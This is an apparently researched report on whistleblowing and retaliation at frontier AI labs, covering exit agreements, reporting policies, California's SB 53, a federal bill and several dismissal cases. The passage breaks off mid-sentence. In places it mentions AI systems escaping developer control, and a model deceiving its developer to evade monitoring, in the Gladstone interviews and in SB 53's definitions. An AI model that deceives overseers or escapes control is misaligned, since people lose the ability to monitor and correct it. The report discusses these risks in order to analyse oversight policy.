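An increase in news stories doesn't show whether staff have become more afraid or braver. Fear can lead some people who would once have gone to a manager to go to a journalist instead, while others keep quiet. The increase could also come from braver staff who would once have said nothing. Or there could be more stories because more things are going wrong, the companies employ more people, or more journalists cover them.

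An employee who talks to a reporter may also have spoken up at work. Former employees in one of the xAI cases said that safety teams had repeatedly warned management that the company's tools could produce sexual images of children.

There is some direct evidence of fear. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers and works with AIWI, says that many people choose anonymity because they fear retaliation, though it probably hears mostly from people frightened enough to seek help. AIWI's list also includes one anonymous source's report that OpenAI had built a version of ChatGPT that searched internal messages and documents for people who could have leaked information. If employees believe that report, fewer may talk to reporters next year, and a lower count would then indicate more fear.

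*Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* draws on interviews with current and former staff of frontier labs, and reports that many did not know, understand or trust their company's official reporting system. One interviewee expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" for using it. This is evidence that employees can fear speaking up without expecting to lose their jobs. But "many" is not a percentage, and staff with a grievance may have been more willing to be interviewed.

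### The Gladstone interviews of 2024

An older set of interviews suggests another motive for staying quiet in public. For a report on AI and national security commissioned by the US State Department, the company Gladstone AI spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) reports that some of these employees privately described worries about their own labs. One complained of a lax approach to safety, and another thought their lab could not contain an AI that tried to escape its control. Others thought the labs' security was too weak to keep out determined thieves. The four companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

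Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, said that many of these people expected to lose their influence over important decisions if they blew the whistle publicly. An employee who reasons this way may still be willing to argue inside the company, and may be right that she can do more good there. Outsiders would see little dissent at a company with many such employees, even if people there often argued in meetings.

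The report came out in March 2024, so it cannot show how staff behave in late 2026, after two more years of resignations, open letters and new laws. Even in 2024 it was a weak basis for an estimate, because the 200 interviewees included outside experts and the report does not name the employees or their labs. The interviews are good evidence that some employees had serious concerns they were not prepared to make public.

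### A survey that could settle the question

A better survey would start from a complete list of the people it is meant to describe. The labs could draw this list from their payroll records and give it to an independent university team, which would choose people at random and report how many replied. The list should include people who left in the past two years, because the most worried may have left, and contractors, because workers who label data may see things that senior researchers do not. If the labs refused, the team could build a rougher list from professional profiles and research papers, but it would miss many of the less visible staff.

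AIWI has designed a survey with some of these features. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take part, and Coventry University's ethics board has approved the survey. The questions cover which concerns people could raise, what stops them, and how companies assess the concerns they receive. To keep out impostors, AIWI recruits through routes it can check, looks for contradictory answers, and asks trivial questions that only an insider could answer.

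Verifying survey responses makes it harder to keep them anonymous. AIWI promises that it collects no metadata, meaning information about how and when someone responds, but it also says that it monitors metadata on survey completion to catch false entries, a discrepancy that a nervous employee might notice. AIWI lets people leave out their employer's name, which protects them but makes it harder to compare companies. Because it invites anyone eligible to take part instead of drawing names from a list, it cannot calculate a true response rate.

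Randomised response is a survey technique that can hide people's true answers even from the researchers. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965. In one later version, each respondent secretly rolls a die before answering whether she has withheld a safety concern. She must answer yes if she rolls a one and no if she rolls a six, and otherwise she tells the truth. Nobody who sees her "yes" can know whether she has withheld a concern or just rolled a one.

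The researchers can still estimate the overall share of people who have withheld a concern. They expect a sixth of people to say yes because of the die and two thirds to answer truthfully. If 45 per cent say yes, the estimate is (0.45 − 0.167) ÷ 0.667, or about 42 per cent. The die adds noise, so the method needs more than twice as many respondents as a direct question would for the same precision. It also depends on people trusting it enough to follow the rules.

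The questions should ask about a short, recent period and separate having a concern from withholding it:

1. In the past three months, did you believe that a model, test, security arrangement or release could cause serious harm?
2. If so, think of the most recent occasion. Did you tell anyone with the power to act?
3. If not, why not? Had someone else already reported it, did you find out you were wrong, did you lack the time or energy, did you think it would make no difference, or did you fear the consequences?
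4. If you did tell someone, what happened to the concern, and what happened to you?

Suppose 1,000 employees answer a survey and 200 of them had a concern. Of these, 140 told someone who could act and 15 said nothing because a colleague already had. The remaining 45, who withheld it for other reasons, are 22.5 per cent of those with a concern and 4.5 per cent of all respondents. Readers can learn much more about a company from these two percentages than from the share of people who have ever kept quiet in a meeting.

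The team would have to ask a comparison group the same questions to learn whether frontier labs are unusual. Engineers with similar pay at large software or chip companies would be a reasonable choice, because they also hold valuable shares and work toward launch dates. A second group from aviation or nuclear power would show how lab staff compare with people in industries where employers have spent decades encouraging staff to report danger.

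The survey would have to be large. Suppose 30 per cent of concerned employees stay silent at the comparison companies and 40 per cent at the labs. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, the team would need about 360 people with concerns in each group. If one employee in five has had a concern in the past three months, that means about 1,800 replies from the labs and 1,800 from the comparison companies. Randomised response would more than double the number of replies needed, so the team might use it only for the most sensitive question and accept a less precise answer to it.

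The survey results would be more useful if companies also published how many reports they receive and resolve, as AIWI's *AI Companies* asks them to. If 140 employees in the survey said they had raised a concern but their company's official channel had recorded six, employees would be raising most concerns by word of mouth, and the company would have no reliable way of knowing how many were never followed up.

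## Contracts, reporting channels and legal protection

An employee who raises a safety concern may have a lot to lose. At a frontier lab, the largest potential loss is often her equity, meaning shares or share-like units in the company. Her contract determines how much of that equity the company can take. Company policies and the law determine whom she can tell with some protection.

### What an employee can lose

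Employees earn equity in stages, a process called vesting. Suppose the engineer who found the wrong version number has a salary of $300,000 and was granted equity worth $2.4 million when she joined. Under a common arrangement, she gets none of it if she leaves within a year, a quarter on her first anniversary, and the rest in equal monthly portions over the next three years. After two and a half years, she has $1.5 million of vested equity, equal to five years' salary, and $900,000 still to vest.

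If the lab dismisses her, she normally loses the $900,000 that hasn't vested and keeps the $1.5 million that has. That gives her a reason to be careful until the last portion vests. If her contract also lets the company cancel vested equity, the whole $2.4 million is at risk while she works there, and the $1.5 million remains at risk for years after she leaves.

Employees have more to lose by speaking up when a share sale is approaching. Employees of a private company generally cannot sell their shares until the company arranges a sale to investors or lists on a stock exchange, and the company can often decide who takes part in a private sale. An employee it leaves out keeps her shares but has to wait for another chance to sell them. A public warning just before the sale could also lower the price for everyone. If the price fell by 5 per cent, the engineer and every colleague with the same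 holding would each lose $75,000 on their vested equity.

A stock market listing eventually reduces a company's power over its staff, because they can sell vested shares without its help, usually after a wait of some months. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so its long-serving staff may have less to fear in 2027 than before, though they could still lose unvested shares.

### The 2024 exit agreements at OpenAI

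In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. The agreement lasted for life, and people who signed could not reveal that it existed. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. Piper later reported that some departing employees had only a week to decide, and that OpenAI had warned that people who did not sign might be unable to take part in future share sales.

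Daniel Kokotajlo, who left that spring, refused to sign. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) put the equity he was risking at nearly $2 million in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They are campaigning for stronger whistleblower law, but their figure is close to the $1.7 million The New York Times reported in 2024.

OpenAI backed down within days of the first Vox article. Sam Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause allowing it to do so should never have been in its documents. He said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed. Piper then reported that his signature was on 2023 company documents that gave OpenAI this power. The company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their promises not to criticise it,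 unless the promise was mutual.

Even if Altman was right that OpenAI never took anyone's vested equity, the clause could have silenced people, because they could not know that the company would never use it. Signatories also could not mention the agreement, so outsiders could not tell which former staff had no complaints and which had promised not to voice any.

The open letter that Kokotajlo helped to organise in June 2024, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", had 13 signatories. They objected that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, whereas many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

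1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
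4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

Companies have an understandable objection to the fourth principle. An employee who publishes a document to expose a danger may also help a rival or a hostile government, and may misjudge which parts are safe to release. The signatories partly met this objection by accepting that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one exists.

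### What departing staff sign now

OpenAI said in May 2024 that it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard departure papers. But OpenAI (2026) said in January that its confidentiality agreements prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects, and cited the technology's importance to national security. A former tester can therefore call a launch reckless, but she may break her contract if she publishes the test scores that led her to think so, and readers have less reason to believe her without the scores.

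Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling severe risks, added that any such clause it did offer would not prevent people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed.

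Meta has defended its use of confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements. The Future of Life Institute notes that the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces much of US labour law, ruled some of Meta's clauses illegal. The institute also describes the case of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook. Louise Haigh, a British member of parliament, said Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 fine each time she broke an order against disparaging the company. Meta replied that she had signed the agreement voluntarily. Her dispute is not about AI safety, but it could reasonably make Meta researchers who follow it more cautious about what they sign or say.

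No lab appears to publish its current exit agreement, so outsiders have to rely on the companies' statements and on what former employees reveal.

### Using OpenAI's reporting policy

Suppose the engineer works at OpenAI. Her team leader has told her that the wrong version number can wait until after Friday's launch, and she disagrees. The current version of OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, issued on 12 January 2026, applies to everyone who works for the company, including interns and contractors (OpenAI, 2026).

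Her worry counts as a safety concern, which OpenAI defines as any good-faith concern that its technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, other people or society. One of its examples is a gap in a launch process. "Good faith" means that she reasonably believes the concern needs more attention. She is protected even if she turns out to be wrong, unless she knew her report was false or misleading.

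OpenAI encourages staff to raise concerns in ordinary discussion first, because judging a technical worry often takes detailed knowledge of the model. But the engineer can at any time go to the Compliance team or to the Integrity Line, a reporting service that Compliance manages. OpenAI says the line accepts anonymous reports and has operated since April 2024, a month before the exit agreements became public.

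The next steps depend on the kind of problem she reports. If she believes that her team leader knowingly broke a testing rule, her report counts as a misconduct report, which the company aims to acknowledge within two business days. Investigators then gather documents and interview people, and she should normally receive an update within 30 days.

If an employee thinks a team made an honest mistake, OpenAI treats her report as a safety concern and puts it through a review that it says is not a formal investigation. Compliance and technical experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may pass the matter to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or a safety committee of the board, or they may conclude that the right people have already considered it.

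There is a good argument for this lighter process, since reasonable people can disagree about whether two weeks of extra training matter, and colleagues would become defensive if investigators treated every disagreement as a possible offence. But OpenAI sets no deadline for the safety review and does not promise to hold back a release until the review ends. With the launch due on Friday, the engineer would probably do better to call someone senior than to file a report and wait.

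If she reports anonymously, Compliance can send her questions through the line without learning her name. OpenAI says it cannot use metadata from the line to identify her. Staff have to trust the company on that, whereas the Right to Warn letter called for anonymity that employees could verify. The content of a report can also identify her. If only four people opened the log file that week, her manager has a one-in-four chance of guessing that it was her, and a much better chance if she has already complained to him.

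She can also report to an outside authority without telling OpenAI. The company's examples include several federal agencies, Congress and the California attorney general's hotline for potentially catastrophic safety issues. They don't include journalists, and OpenAI lists leaks to the media as misconduct. The company has therefore not adopted the letter's fourth principle, at least for its American staff.

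OpenAI prohibits retaliation, which it defines broadly. A manager who cuts the engineer's responsibilities or repeatedly isolates her because of her report has broken the policy, even if she keeps her job and her pay. Honest feedback and performance management do not count as retaliation, so if her next review is bad, she and the company may disagree about whether it was retaliatory. After some investigations, such as those into harassment, the company may ask the person who complained whether anyone has retaliated, but it does not mention doing so after a safety review.

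### What the other labs have made public

In mid-2025, OpenAI was the only one of six leading AI companies that had published its internal reporting policy. The Future of Life Institute notes that a code of practice AI companies can sign in the European Union lists publishing the policy as one example of a healthy risk culture. Without seeing these policies, an engineer choosing between two job offers cannot compare how the companies would treat her if she found a fault.

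The other labs' public commitments were narrower. In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised to let staff report possible breaches of the policy anonymously and to protect them from retaliation. That promise does not necessarily cover dangers that Anthropic failed to foresee when it wrote the policy. Google's and Meta's general codes of conduct prohibit retaliation and tell employees to report violations. Those codes are written for the whole workforce and give a tester little idea of who would judge a technical concern about a model.

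The table sets these commitments beside the incidents that the institute had recorded by November 2025.

| Company | Public commitment on reporting | Incidents recorded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A full reporting policy | Safety resignations and the exit agreements; nothing new after mid-2025 |
| Anthropic | Anonymous reports of breaches of its safety policy | No known whistleblower or retaliation case after mid-2025 |
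| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct | Several disputed dismissals at Google; a lawsuit by a former Google Cloud director |
| Meta | A general code of conduct | Illegal contract clauses; the order against Wynn-Williams |
| xAI | No full policy public in mid-2025 | A leak about a project that asked over 200 staff to record their faces |

These records provide little evidence about how safe it is to raise a concern about a model. The Google Cloud director's complaint was about a supervisor who he said was often drunk at work, and the xAI leak was about employees' privacy. The Future of Life Institute also relied on publicly reported incidents, which leave out disputes that companies settle privately. The institute found no incidents at the Chinese developer DeepSeek either, but that is not strong evidence that its employees speak freely.

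### California's SB 53

A statute still binds a company that changes its own policy. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

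The new whistleblower rights cover fairly few employees. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

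A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act itself. She needs reasonable cause for her belief, and she can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The company may not retaliate against her for reporting or use a contract to prevent it.

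The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. A single incident would have to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting any fall in the company's share price. The model would also have to do one of a few listed things, such as give expert-level help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control.

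Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also let covered employees report these matters anonymously through an internal process. Anyone who uses it must receive monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports with its officers and directors, except any who are accused of wrongdoing in them. This could reduce the filtering that weakens concerns as they pass through layers of managers.

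OpenAI's published safety review does not exactly match these rules. The company promises to tell an employee when the review is over but does not promise monthly updates, though it may send them to covered employees anyway. A report that the company has broken the law would also count as misconduct under OpenAI's policy, so the employee should receive an update within 30 days.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, praised the law's secure reporting channel and its requirement to tell staff about their rights, but thought it fell short overall. The law's most obvious weakness is its narrow scope. A company could also reduce the number of "covered" people by making a small team responsible for the relevant risks, even if many others are likely to notice them.

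Employees outside the covered group keep their rights under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. SB 53 expands what they can report by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. If a lab's framework promises to test the final version of every model, releasing one without that testing could be illegal. An engineer who reported it would then have legal protection, even if safety is not part of her job.

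### The federal bill

Federal protection is patchy. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the existing Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, while laws for private-sector workers mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. An employee who warns that a model is dangerous, without alleging fraud or another offence, may have no federal protection.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would fill much of this gap. Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report one of three things:

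- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology;
- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

People could take these reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress, their supervisor or a colleague with the power to act. The danger would not have to reach a fixed number of deaths, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that this suits uncertain risks better than California's threshold. The term "substantial" has been part of federal whistleblower law for decades, so judges could use earlier decisions to interpret it. Those decisions would help answer a company that objected that the term is vague and that routine technical disagreements could end up in court.

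Under the bill, employers could not dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist or harass someone for making a protected report. An employee would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to federal court if the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days. If she won, she could get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. If the engineer, whose salary was $300,000, spent two years out of work, she would be due $1.2 million plus interest. The bill does not mention shares, so a court might have to decide whether she could also recover her $900,000 of unvested equity.

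Under the bill, a company could not use a contract to take these rights away or to force employees into private arbitration first. Had it been law in 2024, it could have stopped OpenAI from using an exit agreement to punish a former employee for reporting a serious danger to Congress. It would have done much less for Kokotajlo, who wanted to warn the public, because it does not protect disclosures to journalists or on social media.

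The AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In late September Grassley had tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter backing the bill that 22 organisations sent to Bill Cassidy, chairman of the committee responsible for it.

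Another route is the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues report that Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to it in June 2026. But a vote to open debate on the bill failed by 50 to 46 in July, and the Senate had not begun the debate by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described lawmakers still pressing to add other measures to the final text.

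If neither route succeeds before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill in the next one, when Democrats will control both chambers. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator and has won a seat in the House, has proposed federal whistleblower protections for AI workers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

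New York's general whistleblower law protects private-sector workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if their employer has broken no law. A House proposal would replace the frontier safety laws of Illinois, California and New York with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In Utah, a bill that would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue died in the state senate in 2026 after the White House opposed it (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*). The European Union protects employees and contractors who report breaches of EU law, and in limited cases, such as an imminent danger to the public, it also protects people who go to the press.

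### Three employees and the rules that cover them

Three hypothetical people work at a large San Francisco lab with a policy like OpenAI's. A safety evaluator finds that a model due for release gives expert-level help with making a dangerous virus. A product engineer finds that a health feature sometimes recommends harmful doses of common medicines. A data worker, employed by a staffing agency, sees the same harmful doses while rating the model's answers. Each tells a manager at the lab, who does nothing, and then considers reporting the danger to the government.

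| | Company policy | California law | Federal bill, if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator, dangerous virus | Protected | Protected under SB 53 | Protected |
| Product engineer, wrong doses | Protected | Only if she reasonably believes the company is breaking a law | Probably protected |
| Agency worker, wrong doses | Protected on paper | Very little protection against the lab | Unclear against the lab |

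California's legislators wrote SB 53 for employees like the evaluator. Her job is to assess catastrophic risk, and a virus could kill far more than 50 people, so she can go to the attorney general. If the attorney general does nothing and she gives her results to a newspaper, SB 53 does not protect that disclosure, and the company could discipline her for it.

The product engineer's feature might hurt more people over a year than many accidents do, but it would hurt them one at a time, so no single incident would come near SB 53's threshold. She is also not a covered employee under that law. To rely on section 1102.5, she needs reasonable cause to think that the lab is breaking a law, perhaps one on consumer protection, and she may need a lawyer to identify it. The federal bill would fit her case better, because a wrong dose is plausibly a substantial and specific danger to health.

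Agency workers have the weakest position. OpenAI's policy offers contractors the same promise of protection as employees, but the company asks them to take some misconduct reports first to their own employer, the agency, which may not want to upset an important client. If a lab asks the agency to replace a worker, the lab has not dismissed her, because it was never her legal employer.

The federal bill would help a freelancer whom the lab pays directly, but it is less clear about a worker paid through an agency. The text in U.S. Senate records defines an employer as someone who pays a worker for work done for them. The worker could hold the agency responsible if it punished her for going to a regulator, but a court might have to decide whether she could also sue the lab. This is a serious gap, because the people who read a model's answers all day may be the first to notice a problem.

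### Why people may not use a good policy

An employee who has noticed a fault still has to find the reporting policy, decide whether the problem is misconduct or a safety concern, write it up for people who do not know the model, and answer their questions. That could take an evening. In a week when she has already worked 80 hours, she may put it off until after the launch, when reporting will seem pointless. Legal protection against retaliation doesn't prevent this delay, because she is putting off the report for lack of time rather than out of fear.

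In a team that prizes agreement, the difficulty starts before anyone makes a report. OpenAI asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. This is a fair test in a team that argues openly. But if everyone believes in the launch, the good intent is obvious, and an engineer may mistake a lack of objections for a settled debate. She may then decide that she merely disagrees and has nothing to report. A formal report can also feel like an accusation against friends, especially if nobody else on the team has made one.

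Protection against dismissal also does little about smaller penalties. A court can order a company to rehire an employee, but it can't make her colleagues invite her to lunch or ask for her opinion. And if she thinks the executives have already decided to launch, a promise that nobody will punish her gives her no reason to think speaking up will change their minds.

Formal channels can still help in overworked teams, mainly because they take concerns outside the team. A compliance officer has not spent a month working towards the launch and does not lose a weekend if it is delayed, so she can be an ally to a worried employee who has none in the team. If she passes a report directly to the board's safety committee, no middle manager can soften it. The report also creates a dated record, so executives cannot later say that nobody told them.

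A reporting channel may also change how managers behave even when nobody uses it. A team leader who knows that the engineer can report to someone above him has a reason to look at the log file himself. A channel that receives few reports may therefore be working well, because managers deal with problems before anyone needs to report them.

Evidence from other industries is moderately encouraging. In a 2020 study, the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed records from a large provider of reporting hotlines to American companies. They found that companies whose employees made more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. The hotlines may not have caused this, since well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. Most of the reports also concerned matters such as harassment or theft, which are easier to recognise than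 a danger in a new kind of software.

American aviation gives people a stronger reason to report. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers since 1976, and it receives tens of thousands of reports a year. If a pilot accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not fine her or suspend her licence. A lab could make a similar offer to a tired tester who realises on Thursday that she ran the wrong version on Monday. A promise that only protects people for raising concerns may not reassure her, because she fears punishment for the mistake.

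From 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish an annual, anonymised report on disclosures received from covered employees. This will be the first official count of how often lab staff report dangers to the state, though it will not include concerns raised only inside companies.

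## When a dismissal counts as retaliation

A ban on retaliation helps an employee only if she can show that her employer retaliated. Suppose the engineer told a vice-president on 20 March that a model was about to launch without the tests that the lab's safety framework required. On 10 May the lab dismissed her, saying it was because she had copied test results to her own laptop. She thinks the copying is an excuse, and the lab says it would have dismissed anyone who did that.

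### What she would have to prove

American employers can generally dismiss people for any reason or none, unless a law forbids that particular reason. A dismissal can therefore be unfair and still be legal. Under most whistleblower laws, the engineer has to establish four things:

1. She engaged in protected speech, meaning that she raised a matter the law covers with someone the law lists. Her warning to the vice-president would probably qualify in California, because breaking a published safety framework can be illegal. A post on X about the pace of AI probably would not.
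2. The employer knew about it. If the security team found the files in a routine scan, and nobody involved in the decision had heard of her warning, her claim fails.
3. The employer harmed her. Dismissal clearly counts, as does a demotion or a pay cut, but colleagues being less friendly usually does not.
4. Her speech helped to cause the harm.

Most disputes are about the cause of the dismissal, because the best evidence of it is in managers' messages and memories. Under the strictest standard, the engineer would have to prove that she would have kept her job if she had said nothing. Under many whistleblower laws, she has to show only that her warning was more likely than not a "contributing factor", meaning one reason among others. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, which means showing that this is highly probable.

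California applies this two-stage test in both its general whistleblower law and SB 53. The state's Supreme Court confirmed the test for the general law in 2022, in a case brought by Wallen Lawson, a paint salesman. Lawson said the manufacturer PPG had fired him for reporting that his supervisor had ordered him to mix unpopular paint in the wrong shades so that PPG would not have to buy it back from a shop. PPG said it had fired him for missing his sales targets, and the court ruled that he did not have to prove this reason false. A federal law on financial whistleblowers uses a similar test, and in 2024 the US Supreme Court held that an employee suing under that law does not have to show that the employer meant to retaliate.

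Suppose the lab's security team recommended a written warning for the engineer, and a manager who was still annoyed about March turned it into a dismissal. Her speech would then have contributed to the dismissal. The company could still win by showing that it had dismissed five other people for copying the same kind of file. If those five had kept their jobs, it would probably lose. The timing would also help her, because California presumes retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected reports, although the employer can rebut that presumption.

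The everyday meaning of retaliation, harming someone because they raised a concern, is broader than the legal one. A lab that fires a researcher for warning the public about extinction has retaliated in the everyday sense, even if no statute covers her warning.

### The secrets a lab can protect

A lab may have spent billions of dollars on methods that a rival could copy from a few pages of notes. Trade secret law protects only information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, so a company that ignores leaks may find it harder to sue a thief. Labs may also be spied on. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer they accused of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room meant for executives.

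A company that welcomes outside scrutiny may still withhold some information. In October Anthropic agreed to give staff from METR, the non-profit that had investigated the Hugging Face breach, "employee-like access" to its systems. It told its own staff to share information with METR but excluded some categories, including the designs of its models, according to the Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report.

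Raising a concern doesn't protect an employee from dismissal for leaking. If the engineer warns her vice-president and the next day sends a rival the company's source code, the lab can dismiss her for sending the code. But a company can use a lawful rule to retaliate, for example by searching for breaches only among its critics. An investigator would therefore want to know whether the rule existed in writing beforehand, what prompted the inquiry, and how the company treated people who broke the same rule without criticising anyone.

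Federal law protects employees who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. This protection does not cover disclosing a trade secret to a researcher at a safety non-profit.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to a report by The Information cited in Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He disputed the allegation and said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to the Free Press Journal.

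On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June, he said that he had removed sensitive material from the document, that colleagues often asked outsiders to comment on documents, and that the company objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He had earlier given board members a memo about weak security. He said OpenAI told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

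If Aschenbrenner remembers the conversation correctly, the memo was a contributing factor in his dismissal. But his account is the only public evidence of what the company told him, and OpenAI denies the link. He might also have struggled to show that the law protected the memo. Weak security against foreign spies is dangerous but not necessarily illegal, and SB 53 did not yet exist.

OpenAI also dismissed Izmailov in the same inquiry. If he had raised no similar concern, his dismissal would suggest that OpenAI punished suspected leaks whether or not the employee had raised concerns.

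### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice-president who led product policy. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that she had opposed a planned "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT produce erotic material for adults. She had told colleagues that the company's protections against child-exploitation content were not good enough, and that it could not reliably keep teenagers away from the adult material.

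OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the allegation absolutely false. Sayidali and colleagues stress that the company dismissed her within weeks of her objections, and argue that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation.

Timing is weaker evidence of retaliation for someone in her job than for most employees. People who lead product policy regularly object to launches, so a dismissal for any reason is likely to come soon after an objection. The date of the discrimination complaint would be stronger evidence. It would help OpenAI if the complaint predated her campaign against adult mode, and help her if a manager solicited it afterwards. It would also matter whether OpenAI had dismissed other executives over similar complaints. None of this is public, and OpenAI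 could not easily publish the file without exposing the man involved.

### The three researchers

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI, and in the summer of 2026 each was pressing the company to change something. The three write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up, and that 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition that popularised it. Balesni helped write a proposal that AI companies should keep their models' written reasoning visible to human monitors. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and told colleagues he feared METR would get too little access.

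On 1 September The Information published an article about the design of OpenAI's new model, Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting "confused".

The researchers' public criticism came soon afterwards. On 10 September Balesni posted on X that he thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans, The Standard reported. Wang warned about racing to build software that improves itself. On 11 September Korbak wrote his post about being glad he was allowed to criticise OpenAI.

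Within weeks of the article, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers and others. According to the Hindustan Times reprint, investigators asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the chats were set to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal dates the dismissals to 1 October, the day the company announced the researchers' departure.

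Over the following days, OpenAI's explanations became somewhat broader but no more specific. On 1 October it said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, and it described a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). On 9 October its research leaders wrote of "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described and said they had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the company also said the three had broken its policies more than once, in breaches that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI has not said publicly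 what the sensitive information was or who received it.

The researchers say that they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company, and that they never received a written explanation. Their individual accounts differ:

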